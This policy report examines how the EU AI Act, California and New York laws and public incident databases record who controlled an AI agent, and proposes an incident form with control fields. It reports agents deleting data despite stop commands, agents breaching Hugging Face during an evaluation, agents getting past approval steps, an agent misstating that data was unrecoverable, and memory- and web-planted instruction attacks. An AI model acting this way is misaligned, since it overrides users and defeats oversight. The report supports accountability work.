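The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include some regulated products and systems used for certain decisions about jobs or credit. These systems must be technically able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that are relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes and to monitoring the system in use (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activemind.legal, *Article 19*). Deployers have the same minimum (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

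These duties have not taken effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Many coding and office agents will probably never count as high-risk.

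The Act leaves most of the logs' content open. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it names no fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation. It also doesn't specify a general field for approvals or require a second party to keep a record. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results, which is close to the approver field that an agent record needs. Technical standards may fill some gaps. As of September 2026, Zhao listed an international standard on AI logging at the final-draft stage and a European one awaiting approval.

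Six months may also be too short for attacks through an agent's memory. If an attacker planted an instruction in January and it caused harm in August, the company could already have lawfully deleted January's log. For some systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office can order a company to retain data, but an order issued after the harm can't recover a deleted log. Companies could avoid losing this evidence by keeping a record of an instruction's origin for as long as the instruction stays in memory.

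## What public AI incident databases record about control

Public AI incident databases rely mostly on news stories, company statements and researchers' write-ups rather than logs, and these sources seldom describe in detail who was in control. None of the five main resources has a dedicated field for handoffs of control. Only the Agent Incident Registry requires coders to record both the AI's role in an event and how autonomously it acted.

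The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups public reports into incidents and had 1,505 incidents on June 17, 2026. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) had 2,249 records that day. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor clusters news stories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's AI Incident Tracker adds its own labels to AIID's incidents. The Registry covers only events involving AI agents and similar systems.

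| Resource | Who was in control | Autonomy | Handoffs | Where the entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, core record | No field; the nearest is "deployer" | No field; a tag marks AI agent systems | No field | Editors reading public reports |
| AIID, CSET labels | No field | Three levels; optional; on fewer than 300 incidents | No field | Two annotators per incident |
| AIID, GMF labels | No field | No field | No field | Annotators reading the same reports |
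| AIAAIC | No field | No field | No field | Editors reading public sources |
| OECD monitor | No field | No field | No field | Clusters of news stories |
| MIT tracker | "Entity": human, AI or other | Named in a national-security assessment | No field | A language model reading AIID's reports |
| Agent Incident Registry | Causal role; required; on all 487 records | Highest level shown in the event; required | No field | A curator searching 17 kinds of source |

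The AIAAIC row draws on Kumar and colleagues, who compared the resources' documentation in September 2026, and on Wang and colleagues, who worked with the records. The row for the OECD's monitor draws on that comparison and on the field list that Perset and colleagues published in 2025.

The GMF (Goals, Methods, and Failures) labels describe what a system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. Sidhu and colleagues explain that each label is marked "known" or "potential", so a coder can enter a likely answer without presenting it as settled. A control field could use the same markers.

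When autonomy appears in these databases, it is nearly always effective autonomy. None of them shows what the settings allowed unless someone happened to mention it in the text.

### "Deployer" and "entity"

AIID's editors fill in four core fields for each incident: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the systems implicated. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines the deployer as whoever "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used the system". With an AI agent, those verbs can describe several parties. In the case of the invented kettle refunds, the shop selected the agent, a manager might have authorized it, and an employee used it, so all three would qualify as deployers.

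The guide also includes attackers among typical deployers, so a criminal would be recorded as one. Allmendinger and colleagues found that AIID listed the hackers in one incident as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system they had exploited. Instead of using the databases' own labels, the researchers had a language model identify the companies again from the underlying articles. The deployer field is not a reliable record of who was in control, because it mixes companies, customers and attackers.

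An entry that names an agent as the controller should also name the organization behind it, and AIID's field can still be used for that. Editors may leave out a specific name when nobody knows it, and the guide warns them not to guess a developer from a system's style or popularity.

The MIT tracker's "entity" label looks more like a controller field because it separates humans from AI, but it identifies the entity *responsible for the risk*, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*. That makes it a judgment about cause. Either value could fit the Kiro outage. Amazon's account of misconfigured access supports "human", and the newspaper's account of an agent choosing to delete an environment supports "AI". A form with separate fields could record both accounts.

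The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to assign its labels, which lets it cover far more incidents than human annotators have managed. It also gives a confidence level for each classification. This is a sensible warning, though readers can't tell from a low score which other answer was plausible. The tracker's national-security assessment lists "autonomy" with "novelty" and "imminence" as part of a threat classification, so "autonomy" may describe the kind of threat rather than how the system was running.

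### AIID's autonomy label

Wang and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC both omit the agent's autonomy level, the number of actions it took after a person's last input, and whether there was any checkpoint. This seems to conflict with AIID's website, which displays CSET's three autonomy levels.

CSET's labels are an optional layer contributed by an outside group. AIID hosts several such layers because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that none of the layers covers the full database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents with CSET labels and described them as an illustration of what annotation could do. CSET's own total is higher, at nearly 300, but that is still only about a fifth of the incidents AIID held in June 2026.

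Coverage is below a fifth for AI agents. CSET stopped labeling before the Replit deletion, the Kiro outage and the PocketOS deletion, so its team could not have labeled any of them. Wang and colleagues' statement is therefore right about the core record, and nearly right in practice for the incidents most relevant to this report.

*Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of incident databases, already listed "Level of autonomy" among the fields of the AI Incident Database (AIID). That field probably came from CSET's first set of labels, which covers about 100 of the database's incidents. An autonomy field that depends on a separate project lasts only as long as that project, so it would be safer to put the question on the form used for every incident, even if the answer is often "unknown".

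Wang and colleagues also say that both repositories omit who bore the outcome. This seems too harsh on AIID, because the harmed party is one of its four core fields. They may have wanted something more specific, such as whether the person harmed had any way to reach the agent.

### Finding the agent incidents

To study control, researchers must first find the incidents that involved agents, which is difficult. Wang and colleagues searched AIID and AIAAIC by the names of 98 agent products, by the repositories' "agentic" tag, and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They then checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had excluded and found that 23 (8.2%) should have been included.

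If that share held for all the records the search passed over, it missed about 230 incidents in addition to the 695 it found, or roughly a quarter of the total. The missed cases in the sample all fitted the existing categories of failure, so the taxonomy probably still holds, but the counts are less reliable. A researcher who relied on titles or tags alone would presumably miss more.

AIID's new guide should help. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the tag for AI agent systems only when the evidence shows consequential, multi-step execution through tools, permissions or delegated authority. A company's marketing or a system's access to tools is not enough. Editors should also describe the authority that the agent exercised, such as deleting files or starting transactions. This description is the closest AIID comes to recording permissions, but it is usually only about 500 characters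 long and must also cover the event, the harm and any important response.

The tag will create a break in the data, much as NHTSA's changes did in June 2025. Editors who revise an older record for another reason don't have to research which systems it involved, so newer records are more likely to carry the tag. A chart of tagged agent incidents by year would therefore rise faster than the actual number of incidents.

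### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is meant to give countries a shared format. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four existing sources, including AIID and the OECD's own monitor. They kept 29, of which seven are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and the type of harm.

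Several of the 29 have some bearing on control:

| Criterion | Mandatory? | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| 3. How the AI system relates to the incident | Yes | Direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance and misuse, human error, or legal non-compliance |
| 4. Submitter | Yes | Whether the account comes from a user, a company, an official or somebody else |
| 9. Organizations that developed or deployed the system | No | The companies involved, with both roles in one field |
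| 13. Unintended or wrongful use | No | A checkbox and a short explanation |
| 24. Interaction of several AI systems | No | Possibly a task passed from one agent to another |
| 26. Maximum autonomy level | No | One of four levels, or "other" |
| 27. Actions taken | No | Possibly who stopped the system, and how |

The criterion that deals directly with autonomy is optional, and it records the highest level of autonomy the system can have rather than the level in use during the incident. A submitter could say in the description whether the system acted alone, but can complete every mandatory field without doing so.

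Criterion 3 is the only mandatory criterion with set answers about human involvement, and those answers classify the human's part as overreliance, misuse or error. Submitters have no neutral option for recording that a person approved an action. The "human error" category covers a data scientist who trained a model on flawed data, an operator who configured or monitored a system badly, and a user who misunderstood it. Submitters are supposed to specify which they mean in free text, but a count of the coded answers alone will combine people who were in control at the time with people whose work on the system ended months earlier.

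In one of the OECD's own examples, an automated car begins to change lanes because it has detected a collision, and the driver, who hasn't noticed the collision, prevents the maneuver. The framework classifies this as user error, but in terms of control it is a successful override, because the driver's decision took effect instead of the car's. Whether the driver was wrong to intervene is a separate question, since the handoff would have been the same if the car's lane change had been a mistake.

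Submitters can select more than one link, which is better than having to choose one. For the kettle refunds, a submitter might tick both "direct cause", because the agents paid the wrong customers, and "human error", because the employee approved the payments. Both could be fair, but a reader would learn nothing about the four-word request that left out the kettle's model.

The mandatory information about the submitter shows whether an account comes from the company behind the system, a user or an affected person, which readers need to know to judge an allegation. The framework also lets other reporting systems make more criteria mandatory, so a country could require submitters to report the autonomy level without departing from the common format.

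In 2025 the OECD planned to let people submit incidents to its monitor using this framework. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* explains that the monitor depended on the media until then. Perset and colleagues list harm type, severity, affected stakeholders, industry, possible future threats and a summary among the information it held at the time. Nothing on their list concerns autonomy or control. They also wanted the monitor to tag news stories with the framework's criteria, but the tags would be limited to what each story reported.

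### What the news leaves out

Incident reports rarely describe an agent's approval requirements, which is one reason Wang and colleagues settled for two levels of autonomy. A journalist writing about a deleted database has good reason to lead with the deletion and the apology, and may not mention the approval settings unless the company and its customer argue about them.

The choice of outlets also affects what a database records about control. Perset and colleagues say the OECD's monitor draws on reputable media selected partly by web traffic. That keeps out a lot of unreliable material, but detailed evidence about control often appears on small sites. The best account of the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer was on the maintainer's own blog. A monitor of popular outlets would pick up only the details that reporters repeated.

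AIID can use blogs and social media posts when they are the only direct evidence. For the first source of a new incident, Atherton and McGregor rank primary documents highest, including regulators' notices, court filings and company disclosures, followed by independent reporting. Between sources of similar quality, they prefer the earliest one that isn't behind a paywall. Company disclosures can be the best evidence of what happened but the least reliable on who was to blame. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that these disclosures may be self-protective and recommend combining them with journalism. This suggests that control fields should name the source of each entry, since company disclosures and journalism will often disagree.

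The databases also contain only incidents that have been made public. Wang and colleagues expect the public record to overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. Failures that a company catches internally rarely enter it. Companies' securities filings don't fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

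The Registry draws on security advisories, researchers' disclosures and court records as well as news. This brings its own bias, because one prolific researcher can change what agent incidents seem to look like. In its main group of 336 records, which covers generative AI systems that acted, 75 have the same independent security-research site as their first source. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

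As Kumar and colleagues point out, companies that publish their failures also appear in incident databases more often than those that keep quiet. Telemetry distorts the SGO data in the same way, making the makers that detect the most crashes look the most dangerous.

### Overlaps and duplicates

AIAAIC and AIID each miss many of the known agent incidents. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in their titles. Only six of the 30 distinct incidents (20%) were in both databases, so AIAAIC was missing 10 and AIID was missing 14.

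These figures can't give a reliable estimate of the true total. If the two databases found incidents independently, the standard calculation would be 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53 incidents, of which 23 were in neither. But both databases draw on press coverage, so a famous case is likely to be in both and an obscure one in neither, which would make 53 too low. The estimate could also be too high, because the same incident may have "agent" in its title in only one database. Kumar and colleagues similarly warn that the Registry's overlapping sources can't be used to work out how many events nobody disclosed.

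Duplicates can also go undetected. Wang and colleagues' full search returned 979 records, and they removed 29 duplicates after comparing titles and descriptions. If the 20% overlap in the small sample had held across the whole search, there would have been about 163 duplicates. The sample may have been unusual, or the search may have found many incidents in one database and missed their counterparts in the other. But some of the 695 incidents in the final collection could still be duplicates.

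Kumar and colleagues merged duplicates more thoroughly in the Registry. They merged 115 duplicates among its 602 candidates (19%), leaving 487 records. They looked for shared identifiers, sources and quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles, and the curator then reviewed every proposed match. They also kept a list of which candidates went into which record, so that others can check or undo a merge. This matters for control because two reports of one event may disagree about who approved what, and keeping only the tidier report would remove evidence of the disagreement.

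Merging depends on what counts as one incident. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a web page that gets agents at four companies to leak data. The Registry would normally make this one record, because it counts a campaign once regardless of the number of victims. AIID's guide allows one incident for the campaign and a separate, linked incident for each event worth finding on its own. The same attack could therefore add one incident with an attacker in control to the Registry and five to AIID.

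Allmendinger and colleagues combined records from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into a set of 9,001 distinct incidents. Of these, 6,129, or about two-thirds, came only from the monitor, which has no field for control or autonomy. The researchers had to work out for themselves which records described the same incident. Users of SGO data have NHTSA's "Same Incident ID" for this, though it is imperfect. If each AI database listed the others' identifiers for the same event, researchers could compare their control entries without first guessing which records match.

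### Compared with crash reports

Under the SGO, the company whose product may be defective writes the report and can ask to keep the narrative confidential. No company has this control over reports in AIID. Anyone can submit one, and editors are supposed to preserve the full wording of each source and add later sources to the same incident. The record of an incident can therefore include a newspaper's allegation, the company's denial and a court's finding. If the company changes its account, the earlier version can remain in the record.

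AIID also includes some near misses, which NHTSA declines to collect. AIID counts a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. For AI agents, the rule would include cases where a bank employee stops an agent's payment but exclude cases where an automated check blocks it. A user who refuses an approval request is a borderline case, because the request is a built-in safeguard but the refusal is the user's own decision. The guide doesn't settle whether these refusals count, but it should, because they are the clearest examples of approval requests preventing harm.

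The main weakness of the AI databases is that their editors cannot demand logs. NHTSA can investigate when a report lacks detail and fine a company that doesn't answer, while AIID's editors can only wait for somebody to publish more. Nobody is required to correct entries, either. The OECD monitor's reference to "permanent data loss" at Replit, for example, is an early claim that stayed in place after later news contradicted it.

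A mistake can also look confirmed because it appears in several databases. The MIT tracker uses AIID's reports, and the Registry relies on AIID's English summaries for some events elsewhere in the world. If the only article on an incident contained the false claim that nobody had approved the agent's action, that claim could appear in all three.

Adding new fields would not supply missing evidence. The Registry's fields for tool access, the agent's authority and whether the harm was reversible all have too little information to analyze. A handoff field in AIID would probably have the same problem at first. A field for coarse autonomy is more promising, because Wang and colleagues coded autonomy as low or high for all 695 of their incidents from the same kinds of sources.

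The better argument for a handoff field is that some submitters could fill it in. Lemkin could consult his own conversation with Replit's agent, and the Meta director knew when she had sent her stop commands and from which device. AIID already accepts public submissions, and the OECD's framework has an option for submitters who used the system themselves. A form could also ask these submitters what the agent was allowed to do without approval, what they last approved, and whether they tried to stop it.

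## What legally required AI incident reports ask about control

Unlike the editors of public databases, a government can order a company to supply the facts of an incident. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report serious AI incidents. Under these laws, control mainly affects whether a company has to report, and the forms contain almost no questions about it.

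| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers (suppliers) of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
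| EU code of practice | Signatories that provide the riskiest general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
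| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

None of the four appears to create a public file of individual reports like NHTSA's. California's reporting portal is confidential, and from 2027 the state only has to publish an annual summary without names.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems, including logging and human oversight, do not start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) puts the delay to December 2027 at 16 months. During that time, a provider could have to report an incident without having been required to keep the logs that would explain it.

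Pustozerova and colleagues treat the reporting duty as applying despite the delay. A provider might disagree, because the Act defines "high-risk" in the same chapter as the postponed requirements.

Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the provider must report once it finds a likely causal link between its system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. This arrangement suits AI agents because the deployer usually holds the records of permissions and approvals.

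The draft guidance would exclude incidents that result from "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider would therefore have to judge whether a user was to blame before reporting an incident. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to user error, and a provider that took the same view of a serious incident could decide not to report it. The word "unexpected" limits the exclusion somewhat, because most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and a provider would struggle to call a careless approval unexpected.

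The final guidance could settle this point, but the Commission appears not to have published it. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

The Commission's draft reporting form has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Sidhu and colleagues quote two of the Commission's questions: "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" They also list fields for the start, end and detection dates, the product's number in an EU database, and its software and firmware versions. They cite the Commission's form for general-purpose models, but a field for firmware versions fits a form for high-risk products better. They mention a question about autonomy only when they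 describe the OECD's framework.

A hospital software company could truthfully answer that its agent deleted patient records because of a fault in its instructions. It would not have to add, in answer to either question, that a nurse had approved the deletion or that the nurse had seen only the word "Continue?"

The rules for investigating an incident preserve evidence about control better than the form does. The provider must investigate without delay and inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance tells providers to consider whether a change affects "the ability to reconstruct the sequence of events", and gives altered log files as an example. An authority that asked for the logs could therefore still recover the handoffs.

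Many serious incidents will fall outside Article 73 because other EU laws already require reports from banks, energy suppliers and water companies. For systems in those sectors, the draft guidance limits reporting under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights. It applies the same limit to medical devices and excludes cars. A researcher who wanted to know how often approvals had failed across all sectors would need several sets of reports, each with its own form.

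### General-purpose models in the EU

A separate duty covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They can show that they comply by following Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice.

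Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) reports that the Commission's form for these models, published on November 4, 2025, follows Commitment 9. Signatories must describe the chain of events that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This is the closest any of the four regimes comes to a handoff history. But the answer is free text, so the company decides which approvals and stop commands to mention, as it does in the SGO's narrative field. According to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little more willing to write that their agent was in control.

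Several incidents at AI companies have tested this duty. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach and attributed the whole attack to an autonomous agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models were responsible. They had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

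For those five days, the victim could record that an agent had acted but could not name the organization running it. A complete record of who was in control required information from both companies. Arnold and Llerena use the case to argue for stronger requirements to share information.

OpenAI also informed the AI Office about the breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. A third case involved a German wiki, and Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI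 confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code's deadlines do not cover events of that kind.

Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October, and in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's questions focus on how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. These questions are sensible, but the answers would not show how much each agent was allowed to do alone or whether anybody tried to stop it.

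### California and New York

The California Legislature's *CA SB53* requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
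- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior do not count.

The third trigger makes loss of control a condition for reporting. The California State Assembly gives its wording as "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A Meta director lost control of an OpenClaw agent, in any ordinary sense, when it kept deleting her email despite her commands to stop, but nobody was hurt. Reports filed under this trigger would omit any case in which somebody lost control of an agent and regained it before anyone came to harm.

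Only the fourth trigger applies when no harm has occurred, and it concerns deceiving the developer. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin, a user, that he could not recover his data. This trigger would not have covered that statement even if the agent had meant to deceive him.

The threshold for catastrophic risk is very high. CalMatters (2025) gives examples such as a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people, or theft or damage of more than $1 billion. The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. An agent always works through other software, so developers could often dispute how much their model contributed.

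California law requires the state's form to include four items, according to Counsel Stack, a legal website: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state's official page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the portal but doesn't list its questions, so the form may include others.

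The internal-use question helps establish who was running the model, because a "yes" usually means that the developer was also the deployer. A company could complete the other three items without stating whether a person had approved the model's action.

New York's original RAISE bill set its own thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition instead, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, the announced terms included the 72-hour deadline and a start date of January 1, 2027, so New York should have no mandatory reports yet. The shared definition will make the two states' reports easier to combine, but neither state's reports will cover incidents that fall outside it.

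### Incidents that no regulator would hear about

Three cases from earlier sections would probably not have required a report under either Article 73 or California's law:

| Incident | Article 73 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a database | Probably not: a coding agent is unlikely to be high-risk, and Lemkin recovered the data | No: nobody was hurt, and the loss was far below $1 billion |
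| Kiro takes a cloud service offline | No: the outage was in mainland China | No: no reported injury or loss on the required scale |
| An OpenClaw agent deletes email despite stop commands | Probably not: a personal email agent is unlikely to be high-risk | No: the user lost control, but nobody was hurt |

Even for a high-risk system, the EU's reporting thresholds could exclude many cases of data loss. The draft guidance treats the loss of essential records as irreversible only if nobody can reliably restore them, so a dangerous failure of control could go unreported because the records had good backups.

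In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticize both laws for usually requiring reports only after harm has occurred. A developer may see its model do something dangerous and never learn what happened afterward. They argue for reporting before harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. As a precedent, they cite the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. An equivalent for agents might be a duty to report every case in which an agent with access to critical systems kept acting after a person told it to stop.

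They also point out that California's law assesses each incident separately. The faulty login check that Lovable's agent wrote went into more than 170 applications, and each leak might look minor by itself. EU rules require financial companies to combine technology incidents that share a root cause. Those rules also set moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or €100,000 in losses, that companies can measure and that don't require a catastrophe.

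Gomez and colleagues applied eight criteria of their own to ten incidents and compared the design of those criteria with the legal texts. They did not test the laws directly, so their tests do not show how many real incidents the laws miss. Their criticism of the laws is still persuasive because the legal wording supports it.

### Forms that ask for more

In 2025, CSET proposed that mandatory reports cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the circumstances. According to Sidhu and colleagues, CSET also asks for technical documents about the system and whether anyone can remedy the harm. Under CSET's proposal, companies would also report near misses and incidents of any severity, which would include the Replit deletion and perhaps cases in which a person refused a dangerous request.

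The components are deliberately high-level, and "circumstances" could cover an agent's autonomy and human approvals, but companies would not have to report either. CSET's proposal for an independent agency to investigate what companies cannot tell when they report is more useful for establishing who was in control. Such an agency could obtain an agent's logs.

Sidhu and colleagues published a fuller reporting template in July 2026. It includes the system's "level of autonomy" as a prompt in an optional text box about the system's configuration, next to a prompt about connections to external tools. A company could write "fully autonomous", "needs approval for payments" or nothing. "Level of autonomy" suggests how much autonomy the system was allowed, so a reporter might not mention that the agent had got past its approval step.

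Other parts of the template would work well for recording who was in control. Reporters have to describe what the system did, "avoid causal explanations" and put suspected causes in a separate section. They can mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and an incident number links the first report to later ones. But the timeline is only for dates. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, so its start and end would have the same date.

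The paper's separate monitoring guidelines recommend logging approvals to deploy an agent and changes to its tool access. A company that followed them would already have some of the facts needed for a handoff field, although the template does not include them.

### Should the forms include control?

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that many security incidents involving agents will remain hard to understand and prevent unless reports cover autonomy and delegation. Their argument applies especially to mandatory reports, because the companies that file them have the logs. Coded answers would also let a regulator check whether one approval setting keeps appearing in serious incidents, which is not reliably possible with free text.

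Regulators mainly object to the work involved. The European Commission defends a narrow trigger, arguing that authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action. That is a reason to limit the number of reports, but it has little bearing on what each one should contain. NHTSA's refusal to add fields in 2026 is more relevant to that question. Sidhu and colleagues similarly want first reports limited to what a company can reasonably provide.

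A two-stage form would answer most of this objection. Article 73 already allows an incomplete first report. The company could enter "unknown" for the controller within two days, then report who was in control, the autonomy setting and the handoffs after investigating.

A more serious problem is that Article 73 discourages honest reporting. The Commission wants it both to teach lessons and to hold companies accountable, which gives companies a reason to avoid entries such as "agent in control". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems with both aims are rare, because the two often call for opposite designs.

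Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two aims. A regulator could require the mandatory report to list the handoffs of control in order, without explanation, and collect people's explanations through a confidential, non-punitive channel. The list would be harder to distort than the explanations because investigators could compare it with the logs.

### Which SGO weaknesses the new laws repeat

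| Weakness | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Vague definitions | Repeated: "serious" leaves much to judgment | Partly avoided: the catastrophic thresholds are precise, but "loss of control" appears to have no definition |
| Self-reporting | Repeated, but companies must investigate and preserve evidence | Repeated, though in California the public can also report |
| Duplicate reports | Likely when a provider and a deployer both contact an authority | Likely when one incident falls under both states' laws |
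| Confidentiality | Worse: no public file of individual reports | Worse: no public file of individual reports |
| No exposure data | Repeated | Repeated |

The SGO's reporting triggers are easier to apply than those in the AI laws. It is clear whether an air bag deployed, but two lawyers could disagree about whether a deleted database counts as serious harm to property. California avoids that dispute by setting numerical thresholds so high that very few incidents will meet them.

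The EU improves on the SGO by requiring companies to investigate. Deployers must also alert the provider, which should reduce the number of incidents that providers never hear about. In California, the company that developed the model must report incidents. If another company builds an agent on that model, the developer may not learn what the agent did.

Duplicate reports of an incident could be useful if regulators link them. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US aviation regulator's database and added details to another 7% that duplicated other sources. For an agent incident, the developer might know what the model wrote, and the deployer might know who approved it. Linking will be harder in the EU because the Act sends reports to different authorities. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, a company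 that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office, while other providers report to national authorities. Two agents built on the same model could therefore fail in the same way but be reported to different authorities.

The new laws make less information public than the SGO does. NHTSA publishes coded fields for each crash even when a company withholds the narrative. California's annual summary will combine incidents, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent was in control in any particular incident.

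None of the published requirements includes a count of how much people use the systems, though at least some companies could supply one. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI needed a count of its users to calculate that share. A regulator could compare incident rates if it had a similar count of agent actions under each approval setting, but the Commission is still asking companies how many incidents they have had.

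## An incident form with control fields, filled in for one case

Existing databases and reporting templates each contain parts of a control record. The form below combines those parts with coding rules based on crash reporting. No regulator or database has adopted this form, and nobody has tested it on a set of incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues consider it an open question which facts an agent incident report should require and which should be optional, so the choice of these fifteen fields is a judgment.

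### The fifteen fields

Seven fields identify the incident and its harm:

| Field and type | Allowed values | Coding rule | Evidence needed | Crash-reporting error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident ID (code) | One permanent code, plus any codes from other databases | Use the same code for every report on the event | Matching system, date and harm | Counting 1,692 records of 977 incidents as 1,692 incidents |
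| Report stage (choice) | First, update, final | Add a new version and keep the old ones | Automatic date stamp | Early guesses that companies had no duty to correct |
| Reporter (choice) | User, deployer, developer, harmed person, outsider | Tick all that apply | The reporter's own statement | Mistaking how a company heard of a crash for proof of what happened |
| System (text) | Product, version, underlying model | Enter what was running at the time | Session record or release notes | Filing Level 2 ADAS as ADS, and the reverse |
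| Time of the harmful action (date and time) | Known, estimated, unknown | Give a range if sources conflict | Log or dated message | Reading "engaged" within 30 seconds as "engaged at impact" |
| Harm and recovery (choice and text) | Near miss, reversed, partly reversed, permanent, unknown | Describe the loss, and update the entry if somebody repairs it | Statement from whoever suffered the harm | Missing severity in 294 of 392 early Level 2 reports |
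| Use (numbers) | Runs and consequential actions under the same setting that month | Companies only | Usage records | Crash counts without miles |

The other eight concern control:

| Field and type | Allowed values | Coding rule | Evidence needed | Crash-reporting error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action (text) | One action per entry | Describe what the system did and leave out causes | Log, or accounts from both sides | Cruise's report, which left out the dragging |
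| Who chose it (choice) | User, deployer, developer, agent, sub-agent, remote operator, attacker, unknown | Enter "user" only if the user specified the harmful action | Conversation and action log | The highest-level rule, which hid drivers who had taken over |
| Who released it (choice) | Person, automated check, nobody, unknown | For a person, add whether the request showed the harmful detail | Approval log | "Remote" covering both steering and watching |
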